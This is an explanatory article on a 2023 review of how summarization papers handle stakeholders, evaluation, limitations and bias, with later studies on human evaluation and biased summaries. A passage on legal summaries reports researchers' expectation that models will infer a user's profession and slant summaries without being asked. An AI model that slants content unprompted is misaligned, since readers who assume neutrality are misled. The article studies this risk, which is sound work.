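# Responsible-AI practice in text summarization research: the 2023 review by Yu Lu Liu, Alexandra Olteanu and colleagues

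## What the review asked and how it was carried out

Automatic text summarization uses a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its main ideas. The text may be a news article that needs a headline, a medical report, a research paper, a meeting transcript or a batch of customer reviews. Summarization is a long-standing problem in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and its use has grown with the arrival of large language models. In December 2023, six researchers based in Montréal published *Responsible AI Considerations in Text Summarization Research* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a review of how people in this field write about the purposes, quality and risks of their work. They read 333 papers published between 2020 and 2022.

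*Responsible AI Considerations in Automatic Text Summarization Research* (Liu, 2024), a McGill University master's thesis adapted from the review, describes two main ways to build a summarizer. An extractive system scores the passages of a document by importance and joins the best ones. The result can read badly because sentences from different places may not follow from one another. The system also cannot rephrase anything, so it cannot turn the transcript line "Alice: I agree!" into "Alice agrees." An abstractive system writes new text, usually with a language model. One such model, BART, first learns to restore texts that its developers have deliberately corrupted, and then trains on pairs of documents and summaries. Abstractive systems can write things that the source does not support. Researchers call these failures hallucinations, though they use the word for several different faults.

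Some errors harm people. A summary may refer to a person by the wrong gender, or become libellous by dropping a qualifier. In Liu's example, the source reads "The suspected murderer ran away" and the summary reads "The murderer ran away." A summary may also lead readers to draw inferences that the source leaves ambiguous or does not support, or give the arguments of only one side of a debate. Liu and colleagues also list vulnerability to small adversarial changes in the source text, and the thesis adds the example of a meeting summarizer that regularly leaves out what female employees said. An extractive system that copies whole sentences will keep the word "suspected", but it can still copy them all from one side of a debate.

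Liu and colleagues studied the practices of summarization researchers rather than testing how often summarizers make these errors. A few earlier researchers had run such tests; Keswani and Celis, for example, found in 2021 that summarizers under-represented language varieties whose speakers were already marginalised. Liu and colleagues asked whether papers identify the people the work is for, what the researchers count as a good summary, and whether they discuss limitations and possible harm. In this setting, a responsible-AI issue is an ethical concern, adverse impact or related problem that the research or its applications may cause or worsen. Liu and colleagues decline to define "responsible AI" more strictly because different communities hold different principles.

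Liu led the project, trained and managed the people hired to code (read and label) the papers, and analysed the results. According to the thesis, co-authors Su Lin Blodgett, Jackie Chi Kit Cheung, Alexandra Olteanu and Adam Trischler came up with the idea. All six authors, including Meng Cao, coded papers and helped with the writing. A joint grant from Microsoft Research and Mila, Quebec's AI institute, supported the work.

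The review belongs to a longer run of work by Olteanu, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research Montréal, on what AI researchers take for granted. Her official biography, Microsoft Research's *Alexandra Olteanu*, describes her research in similar terms. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, examined 35 papers accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which had just begun to require impact statements. They found authors who overlooked vulnerable groups or treated the adoption of a technology as a benefit in itself. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who work on text generation and surveyed 61 to identify goals and assumptions that papers leave unstated. Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Research Needs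 Impact Statements Too*, then asked their own community to disclose limitations and adverse impacts. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) made the general argument in *Rigor in AI*, a NeurIPS position paper. They object that AI researchers mostly equate rigor with the correct use of mathematical, statistical and computational methods, which does little for a study with a baseless premise, such as that a face reveals criminality. They want rigor to cover six things: the background knowledge behind a study (epistemic rigor), the norms and values that shape it (normative), the clarity of its concepts (conceptual), its methods (methodological), the presentation of its findings (reporting) and the support for its conclusions (interpretative). On this account, a summarization paper that never identifies its users has a scientific weakness as well as an ethical one. To colleagues who regard such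 matters as outside AI research, they reply that nobody can choose a problem or claim real-world relevance without taking a position on them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to divide rigor into conceptual, epistemic and operational kinds, with no separate category for values or reporting.

### Collecting and coding the papers

Liu and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and journals. They collected every paper from 2020 to 2022 with the word "summarization" in its title or abstract, except workshop papers, tutorials, system demonstrations and descriptions of shared tasks (organised competitions). After they removed papers that used the word for something else, such as video summarization, 401 remained. They then removed papers in which summarization was only a minor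 part, for instance one of many tasks used to test a language model, leaving 333.

These rules affect the results a little. A search for that exact word would miss a paper that uses only the term "headline generation" or only the British spelling. The review also includes no demonstration papers, which present working tools and so may be more likely than most papers to describe users.

To decide what to look for, the authors first read eight papers on medical literature, medical dialogues, legal cases and emails. Five came from computational linguistics venues and three from venues they group under human-computer interaction and social computing. These three paid more attention to how people use summaries and whom the systems affect, which shaped the early list of things to record. Liu describes the eight in the thesis as unrelated to the main collection, but that probably means only that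 the team picked them separately. All five computational linguistics papers date from 2020 or 2021 and have "summarization" in their titles, and the review's findings on ethics sections include at least one of them, a paper on medical studies by DeYoung and colleagues.

Coding then took three rounds:

- **Round one, 60 papers.** Each of the six authors coded 20 papers, so that two people read every paper. They worked by open coding, which means that they wrote down categories as they met them, compared notes and revised both the scheme and their earlier labels.
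- **Round two, 131 papers.** One author read each paper with the scheme from round one. The group went on discussing ambiguous cases and clarifying the instructions.
- **Round three, 142 papers.** Seven graduate students in NLP did the reading, for 30 Canadian dollars an hour. They had a paid training session of an hour and a half and worked in two-hour video sessions, with an author present throughout to answer questions.

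A paper took about 23 minutes on average. In that time the coder filled in eleven items.

| Item | What the coder recorded |
|---|---|
| Contribution | A new dataset, system, metric or application, a broad evaluation of existing work, or something else |
| Affiliation | Whether any author worked in academia, in industry or elsewhere |
| Research goals | The aim in the abstract and introduction, copied or summarized |
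| Intended domain | The kind of text the work is meant for, such as news, dialogue, medical documents or computer code, or "general" |
| Actual domain | The kind of text the authors used, with the same labels |
| Quality criteria | The properties by which the authors judged summaries, or "ROUGE" where they used that automatic word-overlap score and named no property |
| Limitations of prior work | Weaknesses the authors saw in earlier research |
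| Limitations of own work | Weaknesses the authors admitted |
| Other limitations | Weaknesses the coder noticed and the authors did not mention |
| Ethical considerations | Whether the paper had a section or paragraph on ethics or broader impacts, and its content |
| Stakeholders | Any mention of users, other researchers, people who labelled data or rated summaries, or anyone else affected |

The scheme at first had a single item for domain. During round one the authors noticed that many papers named one kind of text as their target but used another in their experiments. For example, a team might present a summarizer as suitable for any document but train and test it only on news articles. A single label, whether "general" or "news", would have hidden this mismatch, so the authors recorded the target domain and the experimental domain separately, which let them count how often the two differed.

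Much of what the coders produced was copied or paraphrased text, so the authors had to take a further step to quantify it. For quality criteria, they searched for word stems. For example, "hallucinat", "faithful", "factual", "consisten" and "correct" each counted towards factuality, the agreement of a summary with its source. This method is imprecise, since the stem "informat", which counted towards coverage of information, matches "informativeness" but also any ordinary use of "information". For the passages on ethics and limitations, the authors read the extracts and grouped them by theme, going back to the papers where necessary. They ended up with twelve themes for limitations and nine for ethics, including annotator pay, privacy and factual errors.

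### How far to trust the figures

Liu and colleagues do not report inter-annotator agreement, though studies of this kind often do. It measures how often two people who label the same item independently choose the same label. They explain that agreement matters most when there is a correct answer to recover, and they did not intend their labels as a gold standard. They wanted to identify problems and estimate roughly how common those problems are. To ensure quality, they relied on coders who knew the field and on frequent discussion.

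That is a fair answer for items like research goals, which two good coders could describe differently for the same paper. It is weaker for items with a clear answer, such as whether a paper has an ethics section. The authors could have calculated an agreement score for those items from the 60 papers that had two readers, though it would have been hard to interpret because they were still changing the scheme as they read.

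The gap matters because only one person coded each of the other 273 papers, 82% of the total. The work was also divided unevenly. One author coded 84 of the 131 papers in round two. Counting the 20 from round one, that author coded 104 papers, nearly a third of the collection. Two of the seven students coded 42 papers each in round three, and another coded two. Having one person code so many papers makes the labels more consistent, but that person's idea of what counts as discussing a limitation could shift the totals.

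The appendix gives some indication of the error rate. When the authors reviewed the extracts on ethics, they removed two papers that had no ethics section, leaving 45. In one case the coder had copied passages from the abstract, and in the other the "potential impact" passage was really about the paper's goal. The authors don't describe a similar check on papers marked as having no ethics section, so the true number with one could be somewhat higher than 45. They also found that coders had sometimes listed users under "other stakeholders", and sorted those papers by hand.

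The label "general" for the intended domain is a larger problem. Coders gave it both to papers whose authors claim that their work suits any kind of text and to papers whose introductions name no domain. It covers 173 of the 333 papers, just over half. Liu and colleagues say openly that they treat silence about the domain as an implicit claim to generality. But a team that tests on news and never mentions a domain may have had only news in mind. Its fault is an omission, whereas a team that promises a general-purpose summarizer and tests it only on news has made a claim that its evidence does not support. The published totals combine the two cases, so they cannot show how many researchers overclaimed. Someone might be able to separate them using the coded data, which Liu and colleagues offer on request.

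Some counts also differ slightly within the review. The overview table lists 91 papers that contribute datasets, while the passage on ethics sections uses 92. The text gives 11 papers that raise bias in data as an ethical concern, while the appendix gives 12. These differences change the percentages by about two points at most. Liu and colleagues tried to read every eligible paper, not a sample, so the main uncertainty comes from how they coded the papers. That uncertainty is small compared with a gap such as 20% versus 60%, but differences of a few points deserve less confidence.

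The figures describe only the content of papers. A team may have discussed misuse at length and then cut the paragraph to fit a page limit, and another may have pasted in an ethics statement without much thought. Zhou and colleagues chose interviews and a survey because goals and assumptions that authors leave unstated are hard to recover from the literature. Liu acknowledges this limitation in the thesis and suggests that later researchers also examine the released datasets and code, for example to see whether a dataset contains biases that its creators did not mention. The figures also cannot show whether a summarizer harmed anyone, or whether papers with an ethics section led to safer systems.

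The authors acknowledge several other limits. The papers they reviewed are all in English and come from one archive, and papers from venues that focus on applications might differ. Some conferences did not yet require a section on limitations in 2020–2022, so the rules of the time may partly explain the omissions the review found. The coding scheme covers only the issues its designers thought of. Not every coder had training in responsible AI, and the coders did not follow the guidelines perfectly or consistently. Liu also warns against applying the findings to other language tasks, such as machine translation, without a separate study.

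## Saying whom a summarization system is for and whom it affects

Of the 333 summarization papers that Liu and colleagues read, 224 offered a new system, a category that includes models and methods. Among the same papers, 91 offered datasets, 73 offered broad evaluations of existing work, and 36 offered metrics, which are automatic ways to score summaries. Many papers fell into more than one category. Fewer than 2% concentrated on an application. Liu and colleagues connect this emphasis on systems to a wider complaint that AI researchers treat work on data as peripheral and give more prestige to building models.

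### Whom the papers mention

About 24% of the papers mentioned no stakeholders. Another 41% mentioned only human evaluators or other annotators, usually when describing an experiment. The remaining 35% mentioned other stakeholders. Of all the papers, 22% mentioned users, 12% mentioned other researchers, and 7% mentioned anyone else, a category that includes the people the source texts describe. Some papers mentioned more than one of these groups.

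Liu and colleagues suggest that where the papers' authors work may be part of the reason, since companies are often closer to users than universities are. Academics co-wrote about 90% of the papers, and only 26 papers had industry authors but no academics. But 121 papers, more than a third, had at least one industry author, and the review gives no figures on whether those papers mention users more often.

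Of the 74 papers that mention users, about three-quarters say who the users are and how they would benefit. One paper, for example, proposes generating abstracts for research papers to save researchers and readers time. The other 18 are vague. One notes that a user might want an overview or more detail, but doesn't say who that user is.

Researchers mostly imagine two kinds of benefit. In 40 of the 74 papers, the aim is to save labour, for instance by summarizing meetings for office workers or patient files for health professionals. In about 20%, it is to improve a customer's experience, for instance by summarizing product reviews to make shopping more enjoyable. In this second group, the reader is a customer of whoever runs the summarizer, and the two can have different interests, since a shop may be happy with a summary that plays down bad reviews.

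General-purpose papers, which include those that name no domain, rarely mention users. Such papers make up about 55% of the system papers, 26 of the 36 metric papers and 21 of the 91 dataset papers. Twelve of the 18 papers that are vague about users are general-purpose, compared with about 8% of the papers that describe their users clearly. These figures imply that roughly one in ten general-purpose papers mentions users at all, compared with more than a third of the papers that name a domain.

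### Why it helps to have particular people in mind

Liu and colleagues argue that work designed without stakeholders in mind may benefit nobody in particular, and that its authors will find it harder to reason about harm. They cite two earlier papers that Olteanu co-wrote.

Boyarskaya and colleagues borrowed the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts too simple to capture the complexity of what actually happens. They conjectured that researchers often miss harms for this reason, and warned that even a detailed checklist may not help, because checklists tend not to account for differences between technologies and between the people affected. Those people may be neither users nor developers, such as academics whom students rate on a website or musicians whose songs a streaming service ranks. They also quote a dilemma that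 David Collingridge described in the early 1980s, that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to change. The impact statements they examined contain omissions, but this doesn't establish that a lack of imagination caused them.

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, turned the advice into a procedure and tested it. The name stands for Anticipating Harms of AI. The procedure has four steps:

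1. Someone describes a planned system, and a language model proposes a list of stakeholders, which the researchers then refine.
2. The stakeholders become the rows of a grid, and the system's possible errors become the columns.
3. For each cell, the software writes an unfinished story in the second person. In a hiring case, the reader is an applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and who may be harmed because...
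4. Crowd workers and a language model complete the story.

The researchers tried this on five imaginary systems, for hiring, loan applications, content moderation, monitoring of workplace messages and disease diagnosis. Ninety-eight crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 wrote 4,113 completions, and the researchers judged only 7% of them not meaningful. This was a lenient standard, since a completion only had to make sense, fit the scenario and describe a harm, however unlikely. The workers and GPT-3 wrote more about demeaning or stereotyped portrayals when the imaginary moderation system missed toxic posts, and more about lost jobs and other opportunities when it flagged innocent ones.

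Crowd workers and GPT-3 also gave different answers. In the workplace-messages case, the workers' answers covered an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3's covered 14.1, and the two sets together covered 19.2. But the combined set had about twice as many answers, so collecting more answers from either source alone would probably have produced some of that gain.

Nine responsible-AI specialists, seven of them from one large technology company, then brainstormed harms on their own before looking at the tool's results. All nine found harms in the results that made sense and that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the content moderators, whose job is stressful. Some wanted to use the tool as a starting point for teams with no training, while others feared that teams would copy its output instead of learning to think about harm. Several also worried that teams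 would have to read through hundreds of harms instead of thinking them up. Buçinca and colleagues recommend the tool mainly as a second check.

None of this isolates the effect of naming stakeholders, because the researchers never ran the procedure without naming them. The five systems were also classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, rather than summarizers. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* offers a more direct comparison, between participants who read stories about users and participants who read none. Privacy and well-being made up 79.1% of the answers from those without stories, while the story readers spread their answers more evenly over all 17 types of harm. This is better evidence that thinking about particular people broadens the search for harms, though the stories may have suggested some of the answers, and a broad list can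 include far-fetched harms.

Toolmakers have adopted the same sequence. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool for people who build AI applications. A language model suggests uses for the application, then stakeholders for each use, then harms to each stakeholder, and the developer can edit all of them. As *RiskLens* (2026) explains, Farsight also retrieves reports of past AI incidents that resemble the planned application, so the developer doesn't have to rely only on the model's suggestions.

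### Three questions and a news site

Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the intended use context of their work as fully as they can: the stakeholders, the intended domain, and the possible benefits and harms to those stakeholders. In the thesis, Liu breaks this down into three questions:

- **Q1.** Who are the intended users of the contribution, and how would they benefit?
- **Q2.** Who else does this use affect, directly or indirectly, and who takes part in the research or in making the materials it relies on?
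- **Q3.** What kind of input should the system receive, and what kind can it not handle properly?

Liu recommends a typology by the linguist Emily Bender for the second question. Bender (2020) starts from value sensitive design, in which designers identify the stakeholders, find out what they value and design to support it. Direct stakeholders interact with the technology, either by choice, like someone who decides to use a voice assistant, or without choosing to. Indirect stakeholders may be subjects of a query, contributors to the broad corpus (the text that the technology draws on) or subjects of stereotypes.

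Suppose that a news site installs a system that writes a headline for each article. The intended users, in answer to Q1, are the editors, who would spend less time on headlines. That is a labour-saving benefit of the kind most common in the review. Q2 brings in many more people. Liu uses automatic headlines to illustrate Bender's types, and a team could fill in the possible gains and losses like this:

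| Who | Bender's type | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | Direct, by choice | Less time spent writing headlines | Time spent checking them, and blame for errors they miss |
| Readers | Direct, not by choice | A quick idea of the news | A false belief, if they read only the headline |
| People named in the stories | Indirect, subject of a query | A fair account in a few words | An accusation that the article does not make |
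| Reporters | Indirect, contributor to the corpus | More readers for their articles | A distorted claim above their names |
| Stereotyped groups | Indirect, subject of stereotypes | None obvious | Headlines that give a suspect's origin only when the suspect belongs to the group |

Readers count as direct stakeholders not by choice because they may not know that software wrote the headline. A crime suspect may have the most to lose from a bad headline but has no say in it, unlike an editor, who can reject it before anyone sees it. A paper that discusses only the time editors save would miss the effects on readers and suspects.

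The types don't fit perfectly. Liu counts the writers of the summarized articles as contributors to the corpus, but the label seems equally apt for reporters elsewhere whose old articles and headlines trained the model, and who may never have heard of the site. The second half of Q2 also covers people who aren't in the table, such as the evaluators whom the researchers pay to rate headlines.

Q3 concerns the articles. Liu suggests that researchers consider how many documents the system takes at once, how long they are, what they are about and who wrote them. The headline system might work well on a short news report but badly on a satirical piece or a live page that changes every few minutes. It might also turn a columnist's opinion into a statement of fact. If the researchers report these weaknesses in the paper, the site's editors can write the headlines for such articles themselves.

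The questions also apply to papers that don't build systems. The users of a broad evaluation may be other researchers, who learn from it which tools have weaknesses. For a metric, Q3 becomes about which summaries the metric can score.

### Research with no particular user

Liu and colleagues suggest that even in general-purpose work, it may help to imagine a few different user profiles and how each would interact with the system. Someone who devises a better way to train summarizers could object that the method has no particular user and may end up in a hospital, a newsroom or nowhere, so listing the people it might affect would be guesswork. But the researcher doesn't need to predict the actual users. For example, a method that makes summaries shorter might please someone who reads the news on a train but endanger a patient whose doctor relies on a summary of the file.

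Boyarskaya and colleagues give a reason to take the reply seriously when they object to the assumption that general-purpose algorithms are neutral. They argue that researchers may develop even a generic tool with particular applications and people in mind. Their example is the sentiment classifier, which labels the feelings expressed in a text. Researchers first developed generic versions to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent.

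The review's figures support the reply less than they seem to, because they show only a correlation. Papers without a stated domain also tend to be vague about users, and Liu and colleagues suggest that authors with no clear application or domain in mind find users hard to imagine. But a team that works with a hospital will probably name both the domain and the doctors because of that partnership, whether or not naming one helps it think of the other. Part of the link also comes from the coding, since a paper that says little about its setting will look both general-purpose and vague about users. Neither the review nor the thesis tests whether researchers who write user profiles notice more harms or build better summarizers. Invented profiles can also repeat their inventor's blind spots, which is why Boyarskaya and colleagues want researchers to consult the people their work may affect.

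Another reason to name the reader, even when no harm is foreseen, is that different readers need different summaries. Liu points out that patients may want a summary of a medical report to cover the diagnosis, while medical staff may care more about symptoms and test results. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested how much the intended role changes a summary. They asked two language models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, for four summaries each of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, half in criminal law and half in private law, which produced 1,600 summaries. In criminal cases, three of the four were for a judge, a prosecutor and a defence attorney, and the other had no stated role. In private cases, attorneys for the two sides replaced the prosecutor and the defence attorney.

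Other language models then listed the relevant facts in each decision and checked which ones the summaries included. The summaries for defence and private-law attorneys left out more facts than those written for judges or with no role stated. Being shorter does not explain the omissions, at least for o1, whose defence summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 380 for its judge summaries of the same cases. Three people with Swiss legal training also rated the summaries of ten cases. They judged fewer than 20% of o1's prosecutor summaries favourable to the defence, compared with 100% of its defence summaries.

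That contrast is large but rests on only five criminal cases, and the three raters agreed only moderately in criminal law and less in private law. The contrast is much smaller on the automatic measure of slant. Cho and colleagues took the share of facts helpful to the defence that a summary included and subtracted the share of unhelpful ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, defence summaries scored 0.012 and prosecutor summaries 0.001, a difference of about one percentage point. Summaries with no stated role scored 0.047, so they favoured the defence more than the defence summaries did.

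The prompts also differed in the instructions that came with each role. Cho and colleagues told the models to be impartial when writing for a judge, but to summarize the arguments that would help the client and rebut the likely objections when writing for a defence attorney. Some of the difference between the summaries therefore comes from the models following these instructions. The study is good evidence that a role together with its usual instructions changes what a summary contains, but weaker evidence about the role alone. Even so, an omission that suits a defence attorney could be a serious fault in a summary for a judge, and a researcher who never names the reader cannot tell whether an omission is a fault.

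Cho and colleagues expect that models will increasingly infer a user's profession from earlier conversations and slant their summaries without being asked, though they did not test this. A lawyer could then pass a one-sided summary to a colleague who assumes it is neutral. To foresee this, a researcher would have to consider the summary's other readers as well as the person who requested it.

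## Choosing and reporting how summaries are evaluated

Once researchers have decided whom a summary is for, they need a way to judge its quality. They usually compare it with a reference summary, often written by a person, and count the words the two share. The best-known scores of this kind are the ROUGE family (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which dates from 2004.

### Scores based on shared words

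One member of the family, ROUGE-2, counts pairs of adjacent words:

ROUGE-2 = word pairs in the reference that also occur in the summary ÷ all word pairs in the reference

Liu shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the reference is "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which contains eight pairs of adjacent words, from "the quick" to "lazy dog".

| Summary | Matching pairs | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
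| "the lazy dog jumps over the quick brown fox" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| "the fox jumps over the dog" | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |

The higher-scoring summary is false. It lacks only one word pair, "fox jumps", the one that shows who jumped. The other summary is true but loses five pairs because it leaves out three adjectives.

Libellous errors can lower the score just as little. If a summary copies a 60-word reference exactly but drops the word "suspected" before "murderer", it loses two of 59 word pairs and still scores about 0.97. Adding a false sentence at the end would not lower the score under this formula, though many researchers use a variant that also penalises extra words.

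Yu Lu Liu and colleagues cite two studies that compared ROUGE with human ratings on text other than news. Feifan Liu and Yang Liu found in 2008 that ROUGE scores correlated poorly with human ratings of meeting summaries, and Cohan and Goharian reached a similar conclusion about scientific papers in 2016. An average score can also hide that a summarizer works worse for some speakers than for others.

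Liu and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the 224 papers proposing systems use ROUGE or similar word-overlap scores, as do 87% of the dataset papers and 70% of the papers that offer broad evaluations. These scores take few resources to compute, are repeatable, and let a team compare its system with older ones, so there is little wrong with using them alongside other evidence. The 22% of all papers, roughly 73, that use nothing else are more worrying.

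### What the papers test, and on which texts

About 52% of the 122 papers with general-purpose systems used only news articles to develop or test them, as did 77% of the 26 papers with general-purpose metrics. All the general-purpose datasets consisted of news. Liu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the most common summarization datasets come from news. A news article usually opens with its main facts, while a meeting may reach its decision in the last five minutes, so a summarizer that has learned to favour opening sentences could do well on news and badly on meetings. A metric untested beyond news may do more damage than a system with the same gap, because other researchers will use the metric to judge their own work.

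The most common quality criterion is saliency, which means including the important information without repetition or padding. About 41% of papers mention it. Linguistic qualities such as fluency and coherence appear in 39%, and factuality in 28%. Hardly any papers mention bias or usefulness. It is odd that so few mention usefulness, since 40 papers in the review aim to save people work. The researchers could have used task-based evaluation, which measures how well people do a job with the help of the summaries. Summarization researchers were already using this method a decade ago.

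Papers seldom name even the popular criteria as goals. About 10% of papers set out to improve or measure factuality, 8% saliency and 5% linguistic qualities. Liu and colleagues think authors who named such a quality as a goal would be more likely to measure it carefully and consider the risks it involves.

Human evaluators appear in 194 papers (58%). The coders noted flaws in how 47 of these papers described or carried out the evaluation. Twenty-two gave too little detail about who the evaluators were. Eleven were unclear about the qualities being rated, for instance asking evaluators to score "importance" without defining it. Nine left the procedure unclear, such as whether evaluators saw the source document. This matters because someone who has not seen the source can judge fluency but not factuality. The true number of flawed papers is probably higher, since the coders recorded only the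 weaknesses they happened to notice and had no checklist.

### Why researchers keep the familiar measures

The interviews and survey by Zhou and colleagues, which covered text generation in general, help explain these habits. Of the 61 survey respondents, 85% said they always or often used automatic metrics, but only half agreed that such metrics were reliable. Some 57% regularly used metrics that others had developed for different tasks. More than half thought it good practice to use as many metrics as possible, and one interviewee said of the usual approach, "you kind of just throw it all at the wall".

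Respondents had practical reasons to use measures they did not fully trust. For 77%, one purpose of evaluation was to report results in a paper, and 55% ranked existing standards and practices among the top three influences on their choices. One interviewee complained that reviewers cared about the number of benchmarks and not about whether a model was less biased. An author who replaces ROUGE with a measure better suited to the users therefore takes a risk.

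Nearly half the respondents put usability among their most important criteria, but only 12% of the academics evaluated their work with users of a deployed system, compared with 46% of other respondents. Automatic metrics influence which systems people rate. Among respondents who hired crowd workers, 47% always or often did so only for models that had already scored well on automatic metrics. A team that does this could discard a system that writes accurate summaries in unexpected words before anyone has read them.

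Only 20% of respondents systematically measured fairness problems other than toxic language, and 37% thought their project had no adverse impacts. Zhou and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and social media, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that the missing criteria in summarization papers reflect the field's incentives as well as individual authors' oversights.

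### Two questions about evaluation

Liu and colleagues recommend that authors consider criteria that matter to stakeholders, define them clearly and choose methods that capture them. In the thesis, Liu turns this advice into two questions:

- **Q4.** Is it feasible to measure the intended impact? If not, what measurable proxies will the researchers use, and how do these approximate the impact?
- **Q5.** How do the researchers evaluate the criteria from Q4, and how do their methods capture those criteria?

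Liu's example for Q4 is a system meant to save doctors time managing patient reports. Measuring the time saved might mean installing the system in a hospital and timing the doctors at work, which few academics can do. A team could instead find out what information doctors need from a report and define an informative summary as one that contains it.

This proxy is based on the doctors' work, unlike ROUGE, but it can still mislead. A summary might contain everything a doctor needs and save no time, because the doctor doesn't trust it and reads the whole report anyway. A small timed trial would help show whether summaries that score higher on the proxy save more time. Liu also suggests asking what would make a summary bad. Here it might be omitting an allergy, an error that could go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of reports.

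For Q5, Liu asks whether the test data cover the inputs the system should expect, whether any reasoning or evidence supports the automatic metrics, and who the human evaluators are and what they see. For the news site that generates headlines, the test data would need to include short reports, and also opinion columns and live pages unless the developers say the system cannot handle them. A ROUGE score against the editors' old headlines would reveal little about false accusations. People could check for those by reading each headline beside its article and marking any claim the article does not support.

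Liu and colleagues extend the questions to dataset builders, because the reference summaries they collect reflect someone's idea of a good summary. If those references leave out what patients want to know, a system that imitates them perfectly will leave it out too.

### Human evaluation since the review

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), including the review's co-author Su Lin Blodgett, took a stricter approach to human evaluation than the review had. They read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long-form generated text, such as dialogue, stories and summaries. They checked each paper for 20 details of the evaluation, and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of these details, but the median paper reported seven and none reported all 20.

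Almost every paper named the qualities that people rated, and 77% gave the number of evaluators. But only about half included guidelines for the evaluators or a reason for choosing those qualities. Twenty-nine percent reported evaluators' pay, and 9% reported a measure of statistical uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. No team used a statistical calculation to decide how many texts it needed. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were three evaluators and 170 texts.

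Only 26 of the 284 papers concern summarization, so this is not a direct repeat of the review. The figures also don't show that practice became worse after 2022, because people who check for 20 listed details will find more omissions than people who record what they happen to notice. The labels are imperfect too. In a test on five papers, the three assistants matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time.

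Mei and colleagues also used language models to sort all 9,172 papers from the main ACL conferences of 2023 to 2025. Their counts for each conference add up to these yearly totals:

| Year | Papers on long-form generation | Of these, with human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The share of papers with a human evaluation fell in 2025, when the number of papers on long-form generation more than doubled. More papers included a human evaluation that year, but the number without one grew much faster, from 298 to 1,146. People checked 356 of the papers that the models had selected and found that 72 did not belong, but an error rate that stayed about the same from year to year would not produce a drop this large.

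Part of the explanation is probably that researchers now ask language models to do the rating. Half of the 284 papers use such model judges, and a fifth of those use them for qualities that no person rated. Unlike ROUGE, a model judge can respond to meaning, so it might notice that the wrong animal jumped. But Q5 applies here too, since researchers need evidence that the judge's ratings are sound. They usually look for it by having people rate the same qualities. Mei and colleagues describe this practice as on the rise, but in their figures it rose from 4% of the relevant papers at the EMNLP conference in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. They also found no obvious improvement in how such papers report the human ratings. If the ratings come from three people readers know nothing about, agreement with them is weak evidence that the judge works.

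Another large study, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), covers a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. These tasks include rating a model's output and labelling data for a new dataset. For each task, they calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported. The average rose steadily until 2021 and a little further in 2022, when the ACL conferences introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, and has risen more slowly since. Liu and colleagues therefore took their sample when reporting was still improving fairly quickly.

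Throughout the period, authors documented the evaluation of models less fully than the creation of datasets. Reporting levelled off for both at about the same time, so the growing number of model evaluations cannot alone explain the slowdown. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that a recruitment method was reported for 90% of tasks, but they found evidence of training for only 19%. Gemini agreed with their final human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. The percentages may still overstate how thorough the field's reporting is, because the team searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", and authors who mention human evaluation that prominently may take more care over it.

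### Measuring bias in summaries

The review found hardly any papers that checked summaries for bias, but several researchers have done so since. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, started with records of the needs of 617 older people in London. A language model produced a male and a female version of each record, identical except for words such as "Mrs" and "he". Four summarization models then summarized both versions at six length settings, which gave 29,616 summaries. The design is based on counterfactual fairness, the idea that if only the person's gender changes, the summary should otherwise stay the same.

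Rickman compared the summaries for sentiment, for terms on themes such as health and appearance, and for individual words. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of these. Summaries by Google's Gemma mentioned physical and mental health more often for men, described men's conditions more directly, and played down women's needs more often. Councils allocate care by need, so women could receive less. Rickman did not test whether social workers would make different decisions, and both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They show that two models of similar size and age can differ greatly, and that an average over both would have hidden the problem.

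The study also gives a good example of Q5. Rickman tested three automatic sentiment measures on the original pairs of records before using them. One gave significantly different scores to texts that differed only in gender, so Rickman dropped it. Without this check, the measure's bias would have looked like bias in the summaries.

A summary of medical research can mislead by omitting whom a treatment was tested on. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) collected 44 systematic reviews, each about children, adults or older adults. They had three models write an abstract for each review from the abstracts of the studies it covered. They then calculated what share of the age-related terms in the published abstract, such as "young adults", also appeared in the model's version.

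All three models kept the smallest share of terms for adults. The gap was widest for Longformer, a model for long scientific documents, which kept 45% of the terms for adults and over 90% for the other groups. These figures are uncertain because only 14 reviews were about adults. Telling the models which age group the studies covered did not reliably help, and GPT-4.1 Nano's share for adults fell from 81% to 62%. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for every model and group. Aghaebe and colleagues report that it tended to move in the same direction as the age measure, but its range was so narrow that a researcher who looked only at BERTScore would see little cause for concern.

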